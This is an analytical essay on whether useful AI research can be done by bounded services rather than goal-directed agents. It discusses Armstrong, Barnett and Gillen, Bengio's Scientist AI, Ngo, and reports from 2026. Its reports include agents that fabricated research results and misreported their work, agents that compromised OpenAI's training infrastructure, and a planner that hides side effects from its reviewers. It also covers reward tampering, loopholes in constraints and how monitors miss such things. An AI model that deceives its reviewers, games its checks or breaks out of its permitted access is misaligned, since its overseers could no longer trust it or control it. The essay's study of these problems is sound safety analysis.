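In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Drexler's at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a harmful plan that a tool might recommend, which is to turn the tool itself into an agent with the user's goal. Someone who asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with their money, energy and influence also has the tool, which may be their most effective resource. Armstrong therefore argued that this plan is the best one for almost any goal, and that it becomes better as the system gets smarter.

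This need not be explicit in the plan. The design might include a copy of the tool's software, or produce an agent as a side effect of something complicated. The plan might also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. In that case nobody has to modify any software, because the system acts through people.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Stopping the current program is different from ensuring that the hardware and software have little effect afterwards. When pressed for details, he described a toy case with one tool design and one agent design, in which the tool's top-ranked plan is to build the agent. He said the real question was how far this generalises.

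Armstrong's argument applies more readily to broad requests than to narrow ones. A component that outputs only the dimensions of a bridge can't recommend that it be made an agent, whereas a system asked how to make a town richer can recommend almost anything, including a permanent role for itself. In practice, developers build agents without needing that recommendation, because customers want systems that carry out the work as well as plan it. The argument gives a reason to expect agents, but an agent acquires a broad and lasting goal only if the person asking had one or the training went wrong.

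### Three plans for a river

A hypothetical example shows what a check on human approval can do. A town asks a planning system how to prevent its river from flooding, and the system finds three plans. The first, raising the river banks, has an 80% chance of success. The second, digging a channel to carry flood water across an old industrial site, has a 90% chance. The third, breaking into the control system of the dams upstream to hold the water back, has a 98% chance but would flood a neighbouring valley.

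If the system scores plans on success alone, breaking into the dams scores highest, so the system will choose that plan even if it has no desire for power.

Now suppose the system also predicts what share of reviewers would approve each plan and multiplies that share by the plan's chance of success. Drexler recommends using such predictions to drop options with bad side effects and to support direct human oversight, though he gives no formula. A side effect of the channel is that flood water would wash buried solvents into a village's wells. Most reviewers who know this reject the channel, but reviewers who miss the problem like the plan.

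| Plan | Chance of success | Approval, all effects known | Score | Approval, solvents missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the banks | 80% | 95% | 0.76 | 95% | 0.76 |
| Dig the channel | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Break into the dams | 98% | 1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 |

If the reviewers know all the facts, raising the banks wins easily. If they miss the solvents, the channel wins by 0.81 to 0.76 and the town poisons the village's water. The approval check rejects the obviously criminal plan in both cases, but it protects people only from harms that somebody has noticed. Requiring at least 85% approval wouldn't help, because the channel would pass with 90% and then beat the banks on its chance of success.

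Like the formula that rewards persuasion, this score multiplies a plan's value by a chance of acceptance. It is safe only if the system predicts the reaction of people who know everything the plan would do. If the system instead predicts how the town's actual reviewers will react to its own report, leaving the solvents out of that report raises the channel's score ninefold. Someone other than the proposer therefore has to look for side effects, which is the strongest practical reason for Drexler's separate critic.

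A better search makes the critic's job harder. Suppose the system generates 1,000 plans that each have a serious hidden flaw but would score higher than the raised banks if nobody noticed the flaw. A critic that catches 99% of such flaws still lets about ten of the plans through, and the best-scoring of these wins. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's worry about search, and it doesn't assume that the system has any goals of its own. The town can reduce the problem by limiting the search to familiar kinds of flood defence, though it will miss some good ideas. That limit would be hard to accept for a plan to stop other people's AI, because familiar methods may not be enough.

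Drexler also recommends monitoring a design once it is in use. The town could test the village's wells after the first flood and close the channel if it found solvents. If it released an organism instead, tests might reveal the harm just as quickly, but nobody could undo the release.

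## Open-ended scientific research

Critics of Drexler's claim offer research as a counterexample more often than any other kind of work, because much of research consists of finding out what to try next. A town can stay dry using only familiar kinds of flood defence, but a laboratory looking for a cancer treatment has to find new methods if every familiar one has failed. Such work seems to need someone who cares about the answer and keeps changing their approach until they find it.

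### The argument from hard science

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen turned this impression into a step-by-step argument in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but speak only for themselves. Their argument concerns projects that would take many people several years, such as the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. They count an AI system as doing such work only if it speeds the work up about 30 times, which means doing about 97% of it. They accept that a system could write simple programs usefully and safely, but they don't think such a system could greatly accelerate research.

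Their argument has five premises:

1. People can specify large-scale new science only by the outcome they want, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
2. The work runs into many different obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. A system that succeeds anyway must choose its actions according to whether they lead to the outcome.
4. The system must also learn new facts and skills, mostly deciding for itself what to learn, and this changes the system.
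5. Current training methods shape a system's behaviour without fixing the goal behind it, so a system that changes this much will probably end up pursuing something its makers did not intend.

Barnett and Gillen think that getting an AI system to do new science always means specifying an outcome and leaving the system to find the steps. For cancer, they suggest defining success as a treatment that removes every cancer cell from a patient's body and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. This outcome is fairly narrow, and the system has nothing more to do once the treatment works. The need to specify outcomes therefore doesn't show that the system needs a broad or lasting goal. A narrow goal can still give rise to instrumental subgoals, since the system may need money, laboratories and volunteers to achieve it.

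The premise about obstacles is easier to accept. A designer of a fusion rocket may discover that the steel is poor and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another one. Planning for every such problem in advance is impractical. If any of ten things can go wrong at each of a project's 20 stages, the project can unfold in 10²⁰ ways, but a system that responds to problems as they arise has to work out only 20 responses. However, not all important science is like this. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from known examples, without having to negotiate with anyone. Barnett and Gillen could reply that AlphaFold does one step of drug discovery, and that people still handle the problems that arise in the other steps.

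### What steering towards an outcome involves

Barnett and Gillen call a system *approximately consequentialist* if its behaviour is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome. They give a simple mathematical version. Let *A* be the system's early actions, *S* the relevant facts about the world at some later time, and *G* whether the system has achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

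I(*A*; *G* | *S*) ≤ ε

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another, and ε is a small number. In words, once you know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A doctor who finds that a patient's cancer has gone can count the treatment as a success without asking how anyone discovered it.

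Once you know what a system did, the later results add almost no evidence about whether it obeyed a constraint. Most real tasks combine constraints with goals, as chess combines the rules about legal moves with the aim of checkmate.

The definition puts no limit on *S*, which could describe one test tube next week or the whole world for centuries. The argument therefore supports the claim that a system doing hard science must steer towards outcomes, but not that these outcomes must be broad or lasting. Barnett and Gillen also accept that a powerful system could pursue its outcome under constraints, but they worry that the constraints will have loopholes. For example, a system forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make. The better the system is at finding ways to reach its outcome, the more likely it is to find a loophole.

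### Learning during the project

A research system can't learn everything it needs beforehand, because some of that knowledge doesn't exist yet. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do calculations that would otherwise be too hard. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerves carry signals after learning that some squid have unusually large nerve fibres. They could put an electrode inside one of these fibres, but not inside a smaller cell.

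A person could decide what the system learns at each point. Barnett and Gillen agree that this would be safer and is fine for some tasks, but they think it would make hard research much slower. They also say that a supervisor who doesn't understand the problem would approve whatever the system asked to learn. The system would then in effect direct its own learning, although the supervisor might still refuse something obviously harmful.

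If people must do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, the whole project can go at most 1/*h* times as fast. If they do 10%, the limit is ten times, and a 30-fold acceleration requires them to do no more than about 3%. Barnett and Gillen are right that close supervision rules out their target. But a supervised system that completed a century of cancer research in ten years would still be very valuable. This part of the argument bears on the cost claim, and how strong it is depends on whether a competitor is willing to give up supervision to go faster.

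The last premise is about what happens to the system's goals as it learns. Suppose developers train a system to solve puzzles and penalise it whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. They hope it will learn not to tamper, but it might instead learn the false belief that tampering doesn't work, which produces the same behaviour in training. When it later finds out that tampering does work, it starts to tamper. Similarly, a system that learned to make money and to reject anything that looks like stealing might pay someone else to steal.

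These examples show how training could go wrong, but not how often it would. Barnett and Gillen limit the claim to current methods and say that a safe, powerful system is possible in principle. Unstable goals could also make a system useless instead of dangerous. In one of their examples, a system's goals drift with what it reads during a long task, and they think it would most likely break down. They write that their report probably contains mistakes, perhaps including some that would change its conclusions dramatically. The argument is a much stronger objection to the cost and training claims than to the possibility claim.

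### Dividing up biomedical research

In his report's section on biomedical research, Drexler divides the work among many systems and argues that none of them needs a definition of human welfare. For example, one system might look for proteins that a tumour depends on, another might design molecules that block them, and a third might predict which molecules would damage the liver. Developers can score each system on its own results, and doctors and regulators can judge the treatment as they do now. Dividing the work also helps with Wei Dai's example of a planner that proposes to end cancer by ending humanity, because no system is asked to cure cancer.

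The division is harder to maintain when something unexpected happens. Suppose every promising molecule damages the liver. Someone has to decide whether to deliver the drug differently, target another protein or abandon the approach. If Barnett and Gillen are right about obstacles, decisions like this make up a large part of science. Having people make all of them would slow the work, but a coordinating system that made them would be steering the project towards its outcome.

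Even so, the coordinator's task could be bounded. The coordinator could recommend how to spend the next six months' budget and then stop, and a fresh copy could take over from the written record. A project can therefore last longer than the goals of any system working on it, though this arrangement would be less of a safeguard if the record also passed on an aim that nobody had approved.

Human science already works a little like Drexler's scheme. Nobody directs the search for cancer treatments as a whole. Thousands of groups work on grants with end dates and fixed budgets, and they read each other's results. This is evidence that research can be divided without a single director. It is weaker evidence that Drexler's scheme would work, because each group contains people whose ambitions last longer than their grants, and they are often the ones who think of something else to try when an experiment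 fails.

Drexler also expects anyone who can build one very capable system to be able to build several different ones, which can then compete and criticise each other's work. In science, this would resemble one laboratory trying to reproduce another's result. He accepts that human-like learning may be essential for developing general intelligence and that it brings its own risks, but he argues that skills acquired through open-ended learning can then be used for bounded tasks. His disagreement with Barnett and Gillen is therefore partly about when most of the learning happens. His model works less well, and their argument is stronger, if it happens during a job rather than before.

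### Problems with few precedents

Dividing up research also assumes that developers can train a system for each part. In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander asked how they could train one for a problem with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People approach such problems with common sense, which they get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler agrees that some tasks require broad knowledge, reasoning across many fields and the ability to learn while working. He thinks these tasks may also require new kinds of AI system, but says these would still be services.

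Language models have made Drexler's answer more plausible, because they can apply their broad knowledge to an unfamiliar question without new training examples. But Alexander also asked whether agents might be easier to train than services. He imagined developers training a general reasoner in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Such training would be a little like the evolution that gave people their drives, and it might produce agents before anyone noticed or saw a problem. Training language models with rewards is closer to this process than training them to predict text is.

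Animals direct their senses towards whatever helps them reach their goals, and researchers similarly choose which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first. AI systems had managed without directing their attention as agents do, and Alexander's hardest question was whether they always could. If choosing well depends on wanting something, the best scientist will have to be an agent. Alternatively, a system could choose whatever would teach it the most, whichever way the result turned out.

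### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research system, called Scientist AI, that works on this principle. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose work helped establish modern machine learning, and his co-authors want the system to understand the world without trying to change it.

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as having three parts, each of which comes in degrees. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *intelligence* is its ability to acquire and use knowledge, and *goal-directedness* is its tendency to prefer one state of the world to another. A person who is completely paralysed may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A program that sorts images as accurately as it can has no goal in this sense, but one that gives double weight to a particular category has a preference. They argue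 that an AI system needs all three parts to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

The design has two components. The first is a *world model*, which proposes theories about what causes what and weighs them against the data. For a theory *T* that takes *L* bits to write down, and data *D*, the weighting is

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2⁻ᴸ

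A theory thus gets more weight the more likely it makes the data, and less weight the longer it is. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1,024 times less weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories with a hidden agenda, because describing the agenda would take extra bits.

The second component is an *inference machine*, a neural network that answers questions by averaging over the theories:

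P(*answer* | *question*) = Σ P(*answer* | *question*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose two theories about a new drug have equal weight. One gives a 2% chance of serious harm and the other gives 60%. The inference machine should report 31%. An ordinary network might learn only the first theory and output 2% with high confidence, because both theories explain its training data equally well. A doctor who sees 31% would know that the drug needs more testing.

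The system also has to separate what is true from what people write. A language model's training text includes statements by people who are lying or mistaken. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that this drug is safe" as an observation to explain. The drug's safety is one possible cause of that sentence, and the writer's wish to sell the drug is another. The system would also start fresh with each question, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one answer to the next.

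### Choosing experiments by what they would teach

Bengio and colleagues use *information gain* to choose experiments. This is the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. Suppose a cancer drug has stopped working. One theory is that the tumour cells pump the drug out, and the other is that they break it down. If each theory has a probability of 50%, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is correct.

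Giving more patients the same drug wouldn't help researchers decide between the theories, because both predict that it will fail. They could instead add a chemical that blocks the pumps. If the drug should then work 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% of the time under the second, either result would leave one theory at 90% probability and the other at 10%. This would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, an expected gain of 0.53 bits. The calculation doesn't depend on wanting either theory to be true or wanting a cure.

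There are too many possible experiments to compare them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate information gain and another to propose experiments. To generate training data, the system would pick a candidate experiment and a relevant theory, then simulate a result as if the theory were true. The second network would learn to propose an experiment more often the more information it was likely to yield. A separate copy of Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and people would carry out the rest.

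This answers much of Alexander's question about attention, but people would still have to tell the system which uncertainty they care about, because a bit of information about cancer counts the same as a bit about the spots on a beetle. A defender of Drexler's claim can accept this, since people still choose the goal. A more serious gap concerns work whose benefits come later. Building a better microscope may settle no question by itself, yet make a hundred later experiments possible. To recognise its value, the system would have to look several experiments ahead, which brings it closer to the long-range planning that the design is meant to avoid.

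### Objections, and what LawZero has produced

Bengio and colleagues discuss several other ways agency could return. For example, a system that designs experiments to reduce uncertainty might propose tampering with the source of its information. They would exclude such experiments and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it models.

Another difficulty is that a prediction can make itself true. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, and if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should make. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. The system then no longer has to choose between self-fulfilling predictions, but its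 answer is less useful to someone who needs to know how the public will react.

A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. This resembles connecting a plan maker to a machine that executes its plans, and making the predictor safe doesn't prevent it. Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of Scientist AI block harmful requests, but they acknowledge that technical measures aren't enough and that society also needs laws and treaties.

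In 2025, the practical obstacle was scale. Researchers had tested the methods for weighing theories only in particular domains, and only on theories short enough to be handled by a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems. More computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, but the guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power. With finite resources, the system may never find the best theory.

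Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. By January 2026 he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, which drew on an interview in *Fortune*. His team then published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which gives a mathematical argument for the safety of such a system. The argument relies on *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

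LawZero argues in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that serious harm would require the predictor to give many dishonest answers that fit together over time, and that training does not favor such answers. The team concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. Separate code that people can inspect would handle actions such as searching or using tools, and a guardrail would withhold answers that seemed too risky.

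If the conditions hold, this is a good argument that a training method could produce a capable system without broad goals. But it is a mathematical result about a type of system, so it can't show how well a working version would do research, or how much slower it would be than an agent. To find out, LawZero would need to build one and compare it with an agent on the same scientific problems. The training claim also concerns the methods developers use, and the leading companies still train their models on human text and with rewards.

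### Mathematics and machine-checked proof

The most striking claims of new discoveries by AI systems are in mathematics. OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in early October 2026, as Atlantico reported in *IA : quand les découvertes scientifiques deviennent un processus industrialisé* (2026). The company had announced ten new results in August and, in September, a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Later in October it claimed three more advances, including partial progress on the Yang–Mills problem from particle physics. Independent groups were still reviewing those three at the end of the month.

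Many of the October manuscripts include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The motives of whoever wrote a Lean proof are almost irrelevant, because a computer can check whether the proof is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

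A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025, senior OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems, then deleted their posts when mathematicians pointed out that the model had found the solutions in old papers. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* describes both this episode and a later success. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved one of the many problems posed by Paul Erdős "more or less autonomously". He cautioned that mathematicians have never studied many of these problems systematically, so a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty.

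People chose the most famous of these questions long before the models existed. It is harder to judge from a finished proof how much the models did on their own, but the task has a clear stopping point. A system can try thousands of approaches, invent new concepts and abandon dead ends, then stop when the checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

Barnett and Gillen list the Apollo programme and proving Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large-scale research. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof survives review, an AI system will have done work of roughly the same kind as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which would support their view that such work involves steering past unforeseen obstacles. But all the obstacles would have been mathematical, and the system could overcome them by writing more mathematics. It would not have needed to persuade a supplier, raise money or prevent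 anyone from interfering. Mathematics therefore supports the possibility claim well, but it is the kind of science in which bounded goals are easiest to maintain.

### Laboratory science

No program can check an experimental result the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. If a researcher reports a measurement they never made, others may need months to find out. It can also be hard to tell who did the important thinking. Suppose biologists study an enzyme for years and give their data to an AI model, which then works out what the enzyme does. The biologists chose the subject and did much of the preparation. The model's contribution could still be valuable, but the case would be weak evidence about whether discovery needs an AI system with goals of its own.

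In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, AI systems did the research themselves, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. Ten specialists from US national laboratories supplied 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. Nine AI systems worked on every problem, with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. They produced 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions set by the original researchers. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs, and in 21 cases the system narrowed the problem without disclosing it.

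The checking has weaknesses too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, and gave itself the best record, with 11 papers free of violations. Human scientists always agreed with its judgement of a paper's direction, but they agreed about scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. Unreliable checking is a problem for Drexler's division of research because each system would have to rely on what the others reported. If the molecule designer invents test results, the system that predicts liver damage will start from false data.

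Developers wanted systems that do research, but the false reports suggest that training in many cases produced systems that write convincing papers whether or not they have done the research. Rewarding answers that people approve of could produce this behaviour, as LawZero argues, though some of it may be ordinary error. Neither explanation requires a broad or lasting goal. The systems also lacked the persistence that Barnett and Gillen expect of a successful researcher, often writing about a problem they had encountered instead of solving it. Working longer didn't help either. DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly despite averaging 19.5 hours on each problem, while GPT-6 Astra typically took 1.3 hours.

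Another test, ASI-Bench, measures how much harder research becomes when a system has to find its own method. It contains 60 tasks in 11 fields, and the testers vary how much guidance they give. 18 combinations of models and agent software averaged about 51 out of 100 when given the full method, and about 27 when given only the objective and the data. These figures come from the Swedish company Unizen AI, which published them while promoting its own entry. They support Barnett and Gillen's distinction between following a procedure and achieving an outcome, but they don't show whether the systems lacked a lasting goal or something else, such as knowledge or judgement.

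Even a much better agent would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. If an experiment takes 90 days and a person spends one day reviewing the result before choosing the next, an agent that skipped the review would save only about 1% of the time. Bounded systems under human direction could therefore remain competitive in much of biology and medicine. But if the experiment is a computer run that takes an hour, eight hours of review make each round nine times as long. The pressure to remove people is therefore greatest in research done entirely on computers, which includes much AI research.

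## Research that produces new AI systems

The services model depends on AI research more than on any other task. When no existing service can do a task, the model relies on other services to build one that can. The services can therefore cover every useful task only if AI systems can do AI research without the dangerous combination of broad goals and strong capabilities. If that research needed an agent with a broad and lasting goal, people would have to build that agent before they could get the harmless services.

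### Automating the work piece by piece

Drexler expects specialised AI tools to take over the steps of AI development one at a time, from inventing training methods to testing the finished system. People can stay involved in any step, and he thinks they will gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

Each improvement can speed up the next. For example, a better method for training networks also improves the networks that search for training methods. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how much progress an hour of human effort could then produce. He compares the process with today's research community, where loosely connected groups advance the whole field.

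He also argues that human control need not slow this down. Basic research produces building blocks, such as a new training algorithm, that need not affect the world directly, so it requires few human decisions along the way. Applications do affect the world, but human guidance is part of making them useful services. Section 24 of his report distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it, which it places outside the central research loop. For instance, a laboratory might let AI systems run experiments all night and have people decide in the morning which results to use.

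An agent that tests a training algorithm needs computers, passwords and often a network connection, even though the algorithm itself may be harmless until someone uses it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down part of its training system on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service under much tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. In August OpenAI added restrictions for its Astra model, and computing for models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, but the restrictions still slowed research on the most capable models.

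Drexler also argues that the skills needed to improve AI would come before the wider skills needed to model the world, form world-changing goals and seize control. Developers would therefore have a powerful research tool before they had a dangerous agent, and could use the tool in an open process that people can inspect. General models make this order less certain, because writing and debugging complex software takes some of the same skills as breaking into it. OpenAI found preliminary evidence of critical hacking abilities in Astra a month before it announced that it had an "automated research intern". Hacking is only one of the skills a takeover would require, but it came well before fully automated research.

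### Whether the work divides

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, published his objections in *Comments on CAIS*. He was broadly sympathetic to the prediction that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

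His example of a task that doesn't divide into separate services was writing the post itself. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and background knowledge. That impression kept changing as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Similarly, an AI researcher who notices an odd bump in a training curve may suspect a bug, remember an old paper and end up asking a different question, all within a few minutes.

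Ngo accepts that an AGI might consist of modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate. People don't know the best way to divide up thinking, so he expects a system that learns its own divisions to easily outcompete one that meets this requirement. But if developers drop the requirement, "service" can mean almost anything. Each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

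Some of Drexler's safeguards depend on this requirement. He suggests monitoring which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help synthesising neurotoxins to put in food should trigger a warning. This monitoring requires knowing what each service is for. If the parts exchange only long lists of numbers whose meaning arose in training, the monitor may not detect anything unusual.

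Shah's point about end-to-end training supports Ngo, since developers have often done better by training one system on a whole task than by assembling parts. Drexler replies in section 17 that such training is compatible with the services model. He accepts that it tends to produce black boxes but considers its scope limited. General ability involves many tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, and he thinks developers can best build it by combining well-focused skills. For example, developers could train a translator and a chip designer, each end to end, and the two would still be separate services.

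This reply works well when each task has a score that arrives quickly. It would be weaker if someone could train a system on the whole of AI research, from the first idea to the finished model. That is hard because each attempt could take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Shah himself pointed out in 2019 that every existing training technique produced systems that optimise over a bounded period, and he gave this as a reason why services might come before an AGI agent.

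Ngo also argued that dividing the work wastes effort. People use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to merge them. A merged system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would also save retraining. Language models largely support this argument, since one model can read papers, write code and analyse results. Ngo thought the merged system would be the kind of AGI that people usually worry about. That conclusion also requires an argument about goals, because a model with every ability may still have nothing left to do when its assignment ends.

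### The system that coordinates the others

Even if developers obtain a large set of bounded services, something still has to combine them for each new task, and Ngo thinks this overseer would be hard to keep bounded. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes, because it has to carry out and monitor complex plans (an episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores a system). If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

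Drexler treats coordination as another service. Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded parts, and said their real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete.

In AI research, coordination means deciding which failed experiments to retry, when to abandon a line of work and how to allocate the next month's computing budget. People make these decisions now. If there is a reliable score, a fixed procedure can make some of them by keeping whatever scores best and trying variations on it. An overseer with long episodes becomes more useful when people are too slow and there is no reliable score. The 2026 evidence on AI research is therefore most informative where it shows who or what made these decisions.

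### What the companies report

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation by mid-August, and the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. These figures don't measure how much useful research the agents produce.

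OpenAI also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged success, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. These interventions don't contradict the company's announcement, since its definition of an intern allows for human direction. But they take up people's time, so a system that needed no help would have an advantage.

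OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that output, and the company says people still set its research priorities. This fits Drexler's account, but an agent could influence important choices without writing much about them. A decision to abandon a project, for example, may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

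Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, later that month. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

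Anthropic's figures are also self-reported and come from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. It plans to bring in outside evaluators. "Leads" describes how little direction a person gives during a task, so a system could lead a one-hour task without having any goal that lasts beyond that hour.

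In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People see about 50 of those. This is close to Drexler's picture of monitoring from outside the research loop, except that AI does most of the monitoring.

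Outsiders can't check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that the main alternative, benchmark scores, may not reflect what happens in real laboratories. It proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight.

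### The same model with and without a score

Two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 had very different results. The agents had to answer an open research question in one and raise a score in the other.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent $3,000 for model use, separate computing credits and about six days, and let it delegate work to subagents. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

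The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first ideas also resembled those of the original authors, but they had trouble when those ideas failed. One agent had to design a detector for data unlike what a tabular-data model was built to handle. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests. It then argued in a paper that the kind of detector it had looked for offered no advantage, and it never changed course, although more than 100 hours remained.

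The agent on the other question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had AI reviewers that kept rejecting their drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started over using subagents with no memory of the failed approach, but rarely did. Both finished with more than half their money unspent.

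Ngo's overseer would have to be good at these decisions. The agents may have left money unspent because they lacked a lasting desire to solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues ran a further test that bears on this, using GPT-5.6 Sol on the detector question. Whenever the agent stopped early, a program sent it back to work with a new review of its draft. It spent its whole budget in just over two days and still made no original contribution, which suggests that it lacked judgement more than a lasting goal. However, this was a single run, and the agent used most of its money before it began testing a solution on a larger scale.

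The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that humans will soon lose control of AI research. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company restricts the model's abilities in this kind of research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom have Anthropic affiliations, gave their agents a much more clearly defined job. The agents looked for ways to retrain small language models to remove one of ten faults, such as deception or flattering the user. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and send the retrained model to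 a separate evaluator.

The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each of several benchmarks:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which multiplies the results before taking a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring another.

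For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

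The five agents worked without an AI overseer. Each began every attempt in a fresh session, with a file recording what it had already tried, and all five read a shared forum and a leaderboard. In a test on flattery, removing the forum reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When results can be scored well, a leaderboard and a shared record seem able to provide much of the coordination that Ngo assigned to an overseer.

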